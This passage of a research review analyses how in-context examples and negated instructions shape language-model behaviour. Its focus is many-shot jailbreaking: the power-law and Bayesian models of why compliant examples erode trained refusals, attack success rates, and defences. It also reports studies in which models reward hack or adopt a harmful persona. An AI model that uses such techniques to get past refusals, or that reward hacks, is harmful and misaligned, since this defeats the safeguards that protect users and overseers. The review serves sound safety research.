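After "reverse", those passwords still became more likely than chance. The model gave their tokens an average probability of about 4.3%, which is 13% above the chance level of 3.8%. This is the average over eight runs, taken at the most favourable point in the last stage. At that rate, a whole password would be about seven times as likely as under random guessing, but with $26^{16}$ possibilities the model would still almost never produce one.

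The effect also needed fairly specific conditions. It disappeared without the two prefixes, or when Roger did not freeze half of the network during the penalty stage. It appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when fewer than a quarter of the passwords were held out from the last stage. Roger had in effect taught the model to reverse most of the penalties, and the reversal spread slightly to the rest. The result is an early demonstration that a model can learn usable knowledge from penalised text, but it is weak evidence about how often that happens. Roger also distinguishes the effect from jailbreaks, which usually bring back something the model could do before its safety training.

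Later work has found larger effects with more ordinary material. Hamdan and Yuret, for example, used wrong science answers in training, although their method reversed the answers' influence. Enkhbayar used code instead of passwords and a written warning instead of a penalty. A warning is quite a different signal from a penalty, because only a penalty directly lowers the probability of the text.

### Does naming something make it more likely?

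A model can only respond to a warning in a prompt with what it has already learned. Instructions like "do not mention X" are a simple test. People told not to think of a white bear often find the thought harder to avoid, and several researchers have looked for a similar rebound in language models.

Current models generally follow instructions to avoid something fairly well. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 194 cards from the Italian edition of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using a list of related words. Gemma-3-4B gave valid descriptions for 34.0% of the cards when the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words and 91.2% when it listed them. For GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning, the rate rose from 24.7% to 72.2%, and with reasoning it reached 97.4%. If listing the words had mainly primed the models to use them, the rates would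 have fallen.

It is harder for a model to avoid a word when that word is the obvious answer. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each called for a particular word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. Rana compared the results with $P_0$, the probability of the word without the ban, and fitted this curve:

$$p(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

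The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The model used the banned word in 5% of its answers when $P_0$ was below 0.2, and in 44% when $P_0$ was at least 0.8. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the model had to answer in exactly one word and often had no good alternative.

Most of these failures don't look like priming. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model's most likely answer broke the rule, and in 13% of the cases where it didn't. Together that is about 410 of the 2,500 prompts. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability noticeably but not enough. Priming was more important for words that the model was unlikely to use anyway. The ban failed for only 62 of the 1,004 prompts with $P_0$ below 0.2, but in those cases it had raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. (Some increase is inevitable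 in this group, since a word has to become likely before the model will choose it.)

Rana also tested whether the model fails because it attends more to the banned word than to "Do not". It did so in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes.

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) is consistent with the violation curve. Models followed over 99% of coding rules that matched their default behavior, and compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that went against it. Bans seemed harder to follow than instructions to use something, perhaps because a ban often targets what the model would do by default.

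Some researchers also make stronger claims of a rebound. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models and found that a banned word was generally more probable soon after the ban than after a long stretch of other text. GPT-OSS-20B was the main exception. But any recently mentioned word might become less probable as more text follows, even if the prompt had asked for it. Comparing against prompts that omit the ban doesn't rule this out, because those prompts omit the word too. Several of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, also had no instruction tuning, and the researchers measured probabilities instead of complete replies.

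### The same content under opposite labels

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, ran a comparison that separates the effect of mentioning a concept from the effect of banning it. For instance, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment and either added nothing, told it to include a white bear, or told it not to mention one. They repeated this with 17 kinds of concept.

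In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic made a similar comparison in training. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers trained each model on one of two sets of invented documents, which used the relevant terms about equally often. One set claimed that Anthropic's model Claude always reward hacks when it can, and the other claimed that it never does. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour. The table gives the results for their largest model and those from the other two studies.

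| Behaviour measured | Content absent | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning a concept (Ramnauth and Scassellati) | 10.0% | 48.3% | 0% |
| Reward hacking (Hu and colleagues) | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reasoning about reward (Hu and colleagues) | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code (Enkhbayar) | 16.7% | 83.3% | 76.7% |

In the first two rows, the labels moved the behaviour in opposite directions, as they should if the model uses them. In the last two, the behaviour increased under both labels, which is consistent with priming. The third row may also have another explanation, because some documents in the "never" set claimed that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward, which gave the model a reason to think about reward.

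The 0% in the first row may be slightly too low, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded replies that named the banned concept from at least some of their analyses. They also found that replies that avoided the word were slightly closer in meaning to the concept than replies to prompts that never mentioned it, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, models often wrote about crisis support. This could be priming, or the models may have inferred from the ban what the reply should be about.

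Labels on examples in a prompt can also redirect a model. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, asked Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B to sort political texts into categories. They swapped two labels in the examples, such as "protest" and "rally", but kept the texts and their order the same, so the texts can't explain the changes that followed. Of the test items that a model had previously put in either category, between 45% and 89% moved to the other one, depending on the model and dataset. When the prompt also included the correct written definitions, the range was 9% to 79%. However, these labels were category names, which may be easier for a model to use than a mark showing that an answer is wrong.

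If swapping the labels has no effect, the model may have made little use of the examples at all, rather than absorbing their content and ignoring the labels. In one test in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024), models formed hypotheses from positive and negative examples. Swapping the labels hardly changed the accuracy of the hypotheses, but they were no more accurate than hypotheses formed without any examples. The models seem to have relied on what they already knew, with little influence from the examples' labels or content.

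The T5 experiments suggested that models have to learn to use negative examples, and the same may be true of negated instructions. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) describes a robot control model that succeeded in 229 of 250 trials with affirmative instructions, but in only 31 of 250 when the instruction said what to avoid. After training on negated instructions, it succeeded in 222 of the negated trials and 227 of the affirmative ones. It could still hand over a knife when asked, so it had not just learned to avoid the objects that appeared in negated instructions.

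In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a harmful negative example. They put eight answers containing dangerous advice about money or sport in a prompt, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro unrelated, harmless questions. When the prompt presented the answers as the assistant's own replies, the model gave misaligned answers about 30% of the time. When it presented the same answers as documents to consult, the rate was below 1%. The financial advice also had no effect when the prompt labelled it as negative examples, even though the prompt kept the question-and-answer layout.

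Bad advice in the prompt did not by itself change this model's behaviour, and labelling the advice as negative did not make the model imitate it. Several other models showed no difference between the replies and the documents, so we can't learn much about the label from them. The questions were harmless, so we don't know whether a negative label works as well when the model gets a request it would normally refuse.

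## Why do examples in the prompt weaken trained refusals?

A language model has to predict what sort of reply comes next, even when the request is clear. Pretraining taught it to continue text by all kinds of speakers, and later training made one kind, an assistant that declines certain requests, much more probable than the rest. Examples in the prompt of an assistant complying with such requests are evidence that this text involves a different kind of assistant. They can therefore weaken a refusal without adding any information about the request.

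If this account is right, refusals should weaken in much the same way that models pick up harmless patterns from their prompts. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues measured how models responded to up to several hundred examples. Their tests included harmful requests, yes-or-no questions about malevolent personality traits, and harmless questions that the assistant in the examples answered with insults.

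The researchers ran most of the tests on Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic. They report that 5 examples did not work at all and 256 worked consistently, but their breakdown of the harmful requests is more mixed. Across four categories, the success rate was at most 1.2% with up to eight examples and between 39% and 73% with 205. These figures are now out of date, and Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a shorter account of the research, mentions that the company had already added defences. The figures are still useful as a measurement of in-context learning.

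### The many-shot power law

Anil and colleagues also measured log-probabilities, which followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is the negative log-probability of a harmful reply after $n$ examples, averaged over many requests. A lower value means a more probable reply. $C$ sets the height of the curve, so a large $C$ means the reply is very improbable when there are few examples. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the curve falls as examples accumulate. $K$ is the level the curve approaches as $n$ grows.

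$K$ can be close to zero for a yes-or-no question. It is likely to be much higher for a long reply, because the formula concerns the probability of one particular text, and even a fully compliant model could word its answer in many ways. The measured values for the harmful requests were in the hundreds. A high value therefore doesn't mean that the model is refusing, and it is more informative to look at how the value changes with the number of examples.

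Suppose that $C$ is 8, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $K$ is 0. Each fourfold increase in the number of examples then halves the negative log-probability:

| Examples | Negative log-probability | Probability of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

When $K$ is zero, these points lie on a straight line on a log-log graph, so researchers often call $\alpha$ the slope and $C$ the intercept. In the personality tests, the results for all five models, from four developers, followed such a line once the models had seen enough examples.

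The formula gives an infinite value when there are no examples. Anil and colleagues also tried a "bounded" version, which replaces $n^{-\alpha}$ with $(1+n/n_c)^{-\alpha}$. This curve starts at a finite height and stays fairly flat until $n$ approaches $n_c$. It fitted one of the personality tests well even with few examples.

Anil and colleagues also found power laws on harmless tasks when they tested the base model for Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on six datasets covering trivia, logic, common sense and similar skills. They took the shared pattern as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. This evidence is only suggestive, since quite different processes can produce power laws. But the shared pattern means that the weakening of refusals needs no special explanation.

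The researchers also showed how attention could produce a power law. In their simplified model, an attention head averages information from the $n$ examples, and later layers use that average to write the reply. As $n$ grows, the average becomes steadier, and the gap between the expected probability of a harmful reply and its limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The measured exponents varied, so the simplified model can't be the whole explanation.

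Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer examples. This fits the idea that many-shot jailbreaking relies on in-context learning, which larger models often do better. But the relationship between size and exponent may not be general, because in an older family of models, a formula with the same exponent for every size fitted two harmless datasets well.

Anil and colleagues also found that the behaviour spreads further to other kinds of request when the examples are more varied.

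### What ordinary training changes

Anil and colleagues fitted the power law at several points during safety training, both with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. Both methods raised the intercept, so harmful replies became less likely for any given number of examples. Neither reduced the exponent, so additional examples kept making harmful replies more likely at the same proportional rate as before.

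In the earlier example, where $C=8$ and $\alpha=0.5$, it takes 64 examples to bring the negative log-probability down to 1. It takes 256 if training doubles $C$ to 16, and 4,096 if training halves $\alpha$ to 0.25 and leaves $C$ at 8. If $\alpha$ were zero, examples would have no effect.

Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model concentrates its probability on a few options, which might have raised the intercept without making the model safer. Anil and colleagues tested this by rescaling the trained model's probabilities. Even the best rescaling undid only a small part of the intercept's rise during training, so the change in concentration was not the main cause.

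A higher intercept can be enough in practice if the extra examples don't fit in the prompt. Anil and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that combining many-shot jailbreaking with other methods can lower the intercept again. Context windows, the amounts of text that models can take in at once, also grew from around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models by April 2024, according to Anthropic.

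### Deriving a scaling law from Bayes' rule

The power law describes the curve but doesn't explain why training should change only one of its two parameters. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) assumed that a language model is a Bayesian learner and worked out what the curve should then look like.

Their learner chooses among $M$ tasks, which play the part of hypotheses. Before it sees any examples, task $T_m$ has the prior $\rho_m$. The learner then sees $n$ examples, $D_1$ to $D_n$. If the examples are independent of one another once the task is fixed, their joint probability under a task is the product of their separate probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the posterior of each task:

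$$p(T_m \mid D) = \frac{\rho_m \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(D_i \mid T_m)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \rho_j \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(D_i \mid T_j)}$$

As in Xie and colleagues' account, the prediction for the next example is an average weighted by these posteriors:

$$p(\text{next} \mid D) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(\text{next} \mid T_m)\, p(T_m \mid D)$$

Arora and colleagues then make a strong simplifying assumption, that all the examples are identical. Each one has the same probability $P_m$ under task $T_m$, so the product of $n$ probabilities becomes $P_m^n$. The next example contributes one more factor of $P_m$. Substituting the posterior into the prediction gives the scaling law:

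$$p(\text{next} \mid n) = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \rho_m P_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \rho_m P_m^{\,n}}$$

Real examples are longer and more varied than this, and some are more informative than others. To allow for that, Arora and colleagues multiply $n$ by an efficiency factor $\kappa$, which they estimate from the data. They also reduce the number of unknowns by contrasting the demonstrated task, marked +, with everything else, marked −:

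$$p(\text{next} \mid n) = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{\,\kappa n+1} + \rho_- P_-^{\,\kappa n+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{\,\kappa n} + \rho_- P_-^{\,\kappa n}}$$

Suppose a weather assistant normally reports temperatures in Celsius, but the examples in its prompt all use Fahrenheit. The prior probability that the task is "use Fahrenheit" is 1 in 1,000. A reply is in Fahrenheit with probability 0.8 if that is the task and 0.1 if it is not. With $\kappa = 1$, each example multiplies the odds of the Fahrenheit task by 0.8/0.1 = 8.

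| Examples | Posterior for "use Fahrenheit" | Probability that the next reply uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 14% |
| 3 | 34% | 34% |
| 4 | 80% | 66% |
| 5 | 97% | 78% |

The last column can't go above 80%, because the posterior can't exceed 100% and the model uses Fahrenheit only 80% of the time even when Fahrenheit is the task.

Training could discourage Fahrenheit in two ways. It could make the prior ten times smaller. The model would then need about one more example to reach the same point, and the maximum probability of a Fahrenheit reply would still be 80%. Or training could lower $P_+$, the probability of Fahrenheit when the task calls for it, from 0.8 to 0.2. The posterior would then pass 50% after ten examples instead of four, and the probability of a Fahrenheit reply would never exceed 20%. Arora and colleagues describe the second kind of change as affecting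 the model's knowledge of the task. Their law can help estimate which kind of change a given training method makes.

### Tests on artificial data

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on GINC, the artificial dataset that Xie and colleagues built from five hidden Markov models. They trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers, giving each about the same amount of computation. The models needed at least three layers to learn from examples in the prompt.

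The researchers compared their Bayesian law with the power law, the bounded power law and a logistic (S-shaped) curve. When they fitted each one to all the data, the typical error was between 2.7% and 2.8% of the average probability. The Bayesian law had the highest error by a tiny margin.

The simplified law did best when the researchers fitted the curves to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. Its error was 4.9%, against 6.2% for the power law, 8.1% for the logistic curve and 11.4% for the bounded power law. This advantage is partly due to the simplification, since the original version, which estimates a separate probability for every pair of tasks, had an error of 18.2%, the worst of all.

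Arora and colleagues had built the training data, so they could check the law's estimated priors against the true ones. The five hidden Markov models appeared equally often in training, and the estimated priors were noisy but roughly equal. The efficiency factor also tended to rise with example length, as it should if longer examples contain more information.

They then fine-tuned the models on text from only one of the five sources, to imitate training that favours one behaviour over others. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the priors strongly but had little effect on what the models knew about each source. Past a certain amount, almost all the prior moved abruptly to the favoured source, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach this point. With enough fine-tuning, the models' knowledge of the other sources also deteriorated, so the division between prior and knowledge depends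 on how much training a model receives.

DPO had a broader effect, lowering the probability the models gave to typical text from all five sources, including the favoured one. This is a known problem with DPO, which rewards a wide gap between preferred and rejected text, and that gap can grow even as both become less probable. All four curves fitted less well as DPO continued. Preference training can therefore change more than the prior, but here it did so indiscriminately.

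### A base model and its instruction-tuned version

Arora and colleagues next tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice reasoning, personality questions and harmful requests. The fits were much looser than on GINC, with average errors of 16% to 17% for all four curves. The logistic curve fit slightly but significantly better than the Bayesian law, which did not differ significantly from the other two.

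The most relevant comparison for refusals is between the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the Instruct version, which had also learned to decline harmful requests. Under the Bayesian law, the Instruct version had a lower prior for the unsafe behaviours than the base version. But its estimated posterior for them still rose with more examples, levelling off near the maximum. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changed the prior over tasks without removing the model's knowledge of them. They suggest that developers may devote too little computation to instruction tuning compared with pretraining.

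This result matches Anil and colleagues' finding that ordinary training raises the intercept without reducing the exponent. As with the weather assistant, compliance also depends on how probable the behaviour is once the model has identified the task, so the model can still refuse often when the posterior is near its maximum. The Instruct version generally learned better from examples than the base version, but not on the harmful requests, so its training may have affected more than the prior for those requests.

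These priors and posteriors also can't be observed directly. They are the values that make one particular curve fit best, and the non-Bayesian curves, which have no priors, fit about equally well. Arora and colleagues therefore claim only that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how the models behave, not that they have proved language models are Bayesian learners. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared pretrained models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones revised their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule, which offers some separate support for the Bayesian interpretation.

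### How much does a lower prior help?

If ordinary training mainly lowers the prior, a simple calculation shows how much protection that provides. Suppose the odds that the assistant complies with some kind of request start at one to a million, and each example of compliance is twice as probable if the assistant complies with such requests as if it refuses them. Each example then multiplies the odds by 2, which is the likelihood ratio.

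After 10 examples, the odds are about 1 to 1,000. After 20, they have grown by a factor of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, which makes them slightly better than even. If further training made the prior odds a thousand times smaller, or 1 to 1 billion, the model would reach even odds after 30 examples instead of 20, because ten more examples multiply the odds by 1,024.

In general, the number of examples needed is

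$$n = \frac{\log(\text{prior odds against compliance})}{\log(\text{likelihood ratio})}$$

The prior affects the result only through its logarithm, which is why such a large reduction achieves so little. A change in the likelihood ratio can have a much greater effect:

| Prior odds | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 1.1 | Ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to a million | 20 examples | 145 examples | never |
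| One to a billion | 30 examples | 218 examples | never |

If the ratio is 1, the examples provide no evidence about what the assistant will do next, so no number of them can overcome the prior. Training could lower the ratio by teaching the model that an assistant may still refuse after a long run of compliant replies. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on such cases flattened the slope of the power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although Anil and colleagues had found that similar training raised only the intercept.

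The calculation also depends on the shape of the curve. With a constant likelihood ratio, a thousandfold reduction in the prior adds ten examples, whether the model would otherwise have needed 20 or 200. Under the power law, a higher intercept multiplies the number of examples needed, so the delay is longer for a model that already needed many. We can't tell from the quality of the fits which curve is more accurate, so predictions for prompts much longer than those in the experiments are uncertain.

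### When later examples count for less

Claude 2.0 resisted far more than 20 or 30 examples on many harmful requests. One possible reason is that each new example adds less evidence than the one before. In Bigelow and colleagues' 2025 model of in-context learning, the evidence from $N$ examples grows in proportion to $N^{1-d}$, where the discount $d$ is between 0 and 1:

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + \gamma N^{1-d}$$

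The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence. The odds are even when the two terms on the right cancel out, which happens after

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-\log(\text{prior odds})}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-d)}$$

Setting $d=0$ and $\gamma = \log 2$ gives the calculation above, where the model needs 20 examples when the prior odds are one to a million and 30 when they are one to a billion. If $d$ is 0.5 instead, it needs 398 and 894. Lowering the prior is therefore more useful than the simple calculation suggests, because it adds almost 500 examples instead of ten and multiplies the number needed by 2.25 instead of 1.5. But a long enough prompt would still contain enough examples.

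Bigelow and colleagues also tested whether the prior and the evidence act separately. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about five personality traits or beliefs that it would normally answer that it doesn't have. Before the questions, they gave it up to 128 examples of answers consistent with the trait or belief. They combined these examples with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. They computed the pattern for each trait as the average difference in activity between two contrasting sets of inputs.

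In their theory, steering changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, as a change in the prior would. Steering towards a trait should therefore reduce the number of examples needed, and steering away should increase it, which is what happened. With a term added for steering, the formula predicted the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98. Its predictions of the point where the odds become even had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured points.

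The researchers got similar results when the model had to learn rearranged sentiment labels for financial news, a task unrelated to safety. This is better evidence for the theory than a good fit to a single curve, because they deliberately changed one term and the behaviour shifted as predicted. However, the theory describes averages over many prompts, and the main tests used yes-or-no answers from fairly small models. Steering had no clear effect on some models, and very strong steering stopped producing the expected changes.

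*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies the same kind of curve to another harmless task, in which a model must infer a hidden structure from its prompt. It proposes that more complex hypotheses have a lower prior and so need more evidence. If so, a low prior does not necessarily come from safety training, since a model may be slow to adopt a pattern because it is complex.

### Posterior reweighting

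Recent work applies the same reasoning specifically to refusals. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, describe a model as a mixture of a safe mode and a harmful mode. Safety training lowers the prior of the harmful mode but never brings it to zero. Given the examples $C$, the probability of a harmful reply is

$$P(\text{harmful reply}) = p_s + (p_h - p_s)\,P(\text{harmful mode} \mid C)$$

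Here $p_s$ and $p_h$ are the probabilities of a harmful reply to the request in the safe and harmful modes. Suppose they are 1% and 60%. If the posterior probability of the harmful mode is 50%, the model gives a harmful reply 30.5% of the time, and this rate can never exceed 60%. This is essentially Arora and colleagues' law with two tasks.

Zhang and colleagues treat safety training as changing only the prior, although their formula also allows training to lower $p_h$. They assume, without demonstrating it, that the harmful mode always keeps some probability. If it does, and each example adds a fixed amount of evidence, then enough examples will make the harmful mode dominant. The formula therefore can't show whether better training could prevent this.

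The main addition concerns prompts with more than one kind of example. Examples of harmful replies raise the log-odds of the harmful mode, and examples of safe replies lower them. Similar examples provide overlapping information, so Zhang and colleagues subtract a correction for each similar pair. This is more realistic than treating every example as independent, and it offers one reason why later examples might count for less.

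However, the correction can't hold for large numbers of similar examples, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of examples. Suppose each example adds 1 to the log-odds and each pair subtracts 0.1. Ten examples add 10 and their 45 pairs subtract 4.5, for a total of 5.5. Twenty examples add 20 and their 190 pairs subtract 19, for a total of 1. The second ten examples would therefore undo most of the effect of the first ten, but in Anil and colleagues' tests, more examples generally increased the effect.

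Zhang and colleagues also looked for the two modes, safe and harmful, in the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both text and images. They recorded this activity while the model replied to prompts with different sets of examples, then sorted it into one, two, three or four clusters. Two clusters did best on a standard score that rewards a good fit but penalises extra clusters. This is consistent with two modes, but because the prompts contained different examples, the clusters might reflect what the model had just read as much as how it was about to behave.

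## Do negative and near-miss examples add to that effect?

Examples of a suppressed behaviour make that behaviour more likely. A near miss shows where the behaviour stops, so in theory it should usually protect the trained refusal a little instead of weakening it further.

Suppose developers have trained an editing assistant to put everything in lower case, and its prompt contains some examples of edited words. The assistant's prior is 90% for the rule "always lower case", 5% for "capitals for place names" and 5% for "capitals for all names". The first example is "Lisbon". Its capital L has a probability of 1% under the lower-case rule and 95% under each of the other two. The second example is "maria", which has a probability of 99% under the lower-case rule, 95% under the place-name rule and 5% under the all-names rule. "maria" is a near miss for the place-name rule because it is a name,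 like "Lisbon", but doesn't get a capital.

| Rule | Prior | After "Lisbon" | After "maria" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lower case | 90% | 9% | 16% |
| Capitals for place names | 5% | 46% | 80% |
| Capitals for all names | 5% | 46% | 4% |

The near miss almost eliminates the broadest rule, but it also returns some weight to the trained habit, so the probability that the next place name gets a capital falls from 87% to 80%.

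The near miss makes the lower-case habit more probable again because the habit predicts it too. The habit gives "maria" a probability of 99%, against 50% for the two capitals rules together, so the example roughly halves the odds that the assistant has abandoned lower case. Refusals should work the same way. If a prompt shows an assistant complying with some requests and declining a closely related one, the refusal is what refusal training would lead a model to expect.

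Other second examples would have had different effects:

| Second example | Next place name gets a capital | Next person's name gets a capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 46% |
| Another capitalised place name | 95% | 50% |
| A person's name in lower case (near miss) | 80% | 8% |
| An ordinary word in lower case (distant negative) | 87% | 46% |

The distant negative changes nothing, because all three rules put ordinary words in lower case. The near miss makes the assistant much more precise about people's names, but slightly less likely to capitalise place names. More near misses hardly add to this drop, since a second one would only lower the likelihood from 80% to 79%. The drop almost disappears if the prompt starts with two capitalised place names instead of one.

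The gradient-descent account of in-context learning predicts an effect in the same direction. If a capital counts as +1 and lower case as −1, a new place name might have a similarity of 0.9 to "Lisbon", 0.6 to "maria" and 0.1 to an ordinary lower-case word. "Lisbon" alone would then push the prediction towards a capital by 0.9. Adding "maria" would reduce this to 0.3, while adding the ordinary word instead would reduce it only to 0.8.

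### When contrast changes the task

In both calculations, the examples affect only the choice of spelling rule. Contrasting examples may also change which kind of task the model infers it has been given. People seldom put cases that follow a rule beside cases that don't unless they are teaching the rule. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that its prompt is a spelling exercise, and that a contrasting pair is 50 times as likely in an exercise as in ordinary editing. One such pair raises that probability to 34%.

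This matters if the developers trained the lower-case habit only on ordinary editing. The habit might then be weaker in an exercise. Say its prior is 50% there instead of 90%, and each of the other rules has a prior of 25%. After "Lisbon" and "maria", the probability of a capital on the next place name would be 93%, compared with 80% in ordinary editing. The near miss still lowers that probability slightly, from 94%, but the change of task raises it by more.

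Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, call this kind of gap mismatched generalisation. It occurs when an input falls outside the safety training data but within the much broader range that pretraining covered, so the model can do what the input asks but hasn't learned to refuse in that setting. They distinguish this from competing objectives, where safety training conflicts with the model's training to continue text and follow instructions. Their experiments are old and included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, but the argument doesn't depend on those models. They warned that larger models could make the mismatch worse unless developers also broadened safety training, because a larger model can do more things that safety training didn't cover.

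*SG-Bench* (2024) makes the related argument that developers design safety training around generating text, not around tasks in which a model judges something, and that the training can't cover every kind of prompt. If so, a model could refuse reliably in ordinary conversation but less reliably elsewhere, even when it understands the request just as well.

Some evidence suggests that examples can change the role a model infers. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put harmless biographical facts about Hitler in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The change followed the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues' model predicts. The facts contained no instruction to behave badly, so their effect on other answers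 seems to have come from the inferred role.

Competing objectives could also contribute. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, 2026) attributes the spread of bad behaviour from narrow examples to a conflict between safety and following the context. Telling models to prioritise safety reduced the effect, and telling them to prioritise the context increased it. Contrasting examples might strengthen the context's influence by making the pattern clearer, but this experiment doesn't test that.

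If contrast works by changing the task, the negatives don't have to be near misses. An ordinary word in lower case could make the prompt look like an exercise just as well as "maria" does. So an effect of contrast on refusals would not by itself show that near misses do something other negatives don't.

### Evidence on refusals

There is little direct evidence on this question. Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) report in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* that a model's tendency to complete a pattern from a few examples can override safety training in OpenAI's GPT-5.4. To attribute any part of such an effect to contrast, researchers would need to test otherwise identical prompts without contrast. They would also need to test prompts with distant negatives before attributing it to near misses in particular.

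A second source, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests SafeEnd, a defence that adds a refusal to the prompt, against two attacks. One is plain many-shot jailbreaking. The other is a variant that adds negative demonstrations and affirmations and chooses its examples differently. The table gives the success rates of both attacks without any defence on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench.

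| Model | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, variant | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 68.0% | 74.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 44.0% | 43.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 10.5% | 10.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.2% | 10.6% |

The variant did better in all eight comparisons, but mostly by very little. Chen and colleagues don't give error margins or the number of requests behind each figure. If each figure came from 200 requests, chance alone could easily produce a gap of four or five points. The 21-point gap for Llama on AdvBench would be too large to explain that way, so something in the variant probably helped there.

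The negative demonstrations may not have been the cause. The variant changes several things at once, and Chen and colleagues mention only the affirmations and the choice of examples when describing it. The number of examples is also uncertain. The table's caption gives it as 32, but elsewhere the paper says that Qwen's success rate rose from 22.0% with 32 examples to 39.5% with 256. If the plain and variant prompts used different numbers of examples, the comparison is unfair. The comparison also does not vary how close the negatives are.

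Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, controlled the content of their prompts much more carefully. Every example showed an assistant complying, some with harmful requests and others with harmless ones. The researchers then gave four open models 1,404 other harmful requests, each with two random selections of examples.

They considered three possibilities. A model might learn only that "this assistant complies", in which case harmless and harmful examples should have the same effect. It might learn only from behaviour that departs from its training, in which case harmless examples should have no effect, because it would have answered those requests anyway. Or harmless examples might have an effect of their own, either weakening or strengthening refusals.

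The examples were not interchangeable. Harmful ones had more influence on all four models, though only slightly more on GPT-OSS-20B, which resisted almost everything. To test the other two possibilities, Dai and Patel kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones and fitted this formula:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h+1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b+1)$$

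Here $P$ is the probability that the model complies, $N_h$ is the number of harmful examples and $N_b$ is the number of harmless ones. If $\beta_2$ is negative, harmless examples make the model less likely to comply with a harmful request. The last column below shows what the fitted values imply for 31 harmless examples, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | $\beta_2$ | Odds of compliance multiplied by |
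|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 |

The simplest Bayesian account predicts the result for OLMo. An answer to a harmless request is equally likely from an assistant that refuses harmful requests and from one that answers everything, just as all three spelling rules put ordinary words in lower case. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples remind Llama and Gemma of their role as a helpful and harmless assistant. A Bayesian learner could also behave like Llama and Gemma if one of its hypotheses were that the conversation is devoted to harmful subjects, because harmless requests would be unlikely in such a conversation. But the prompts with more harmless examples were also longer, and the experiment didn't include neutral text of the same length, so some of the reduction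 could be due to length.

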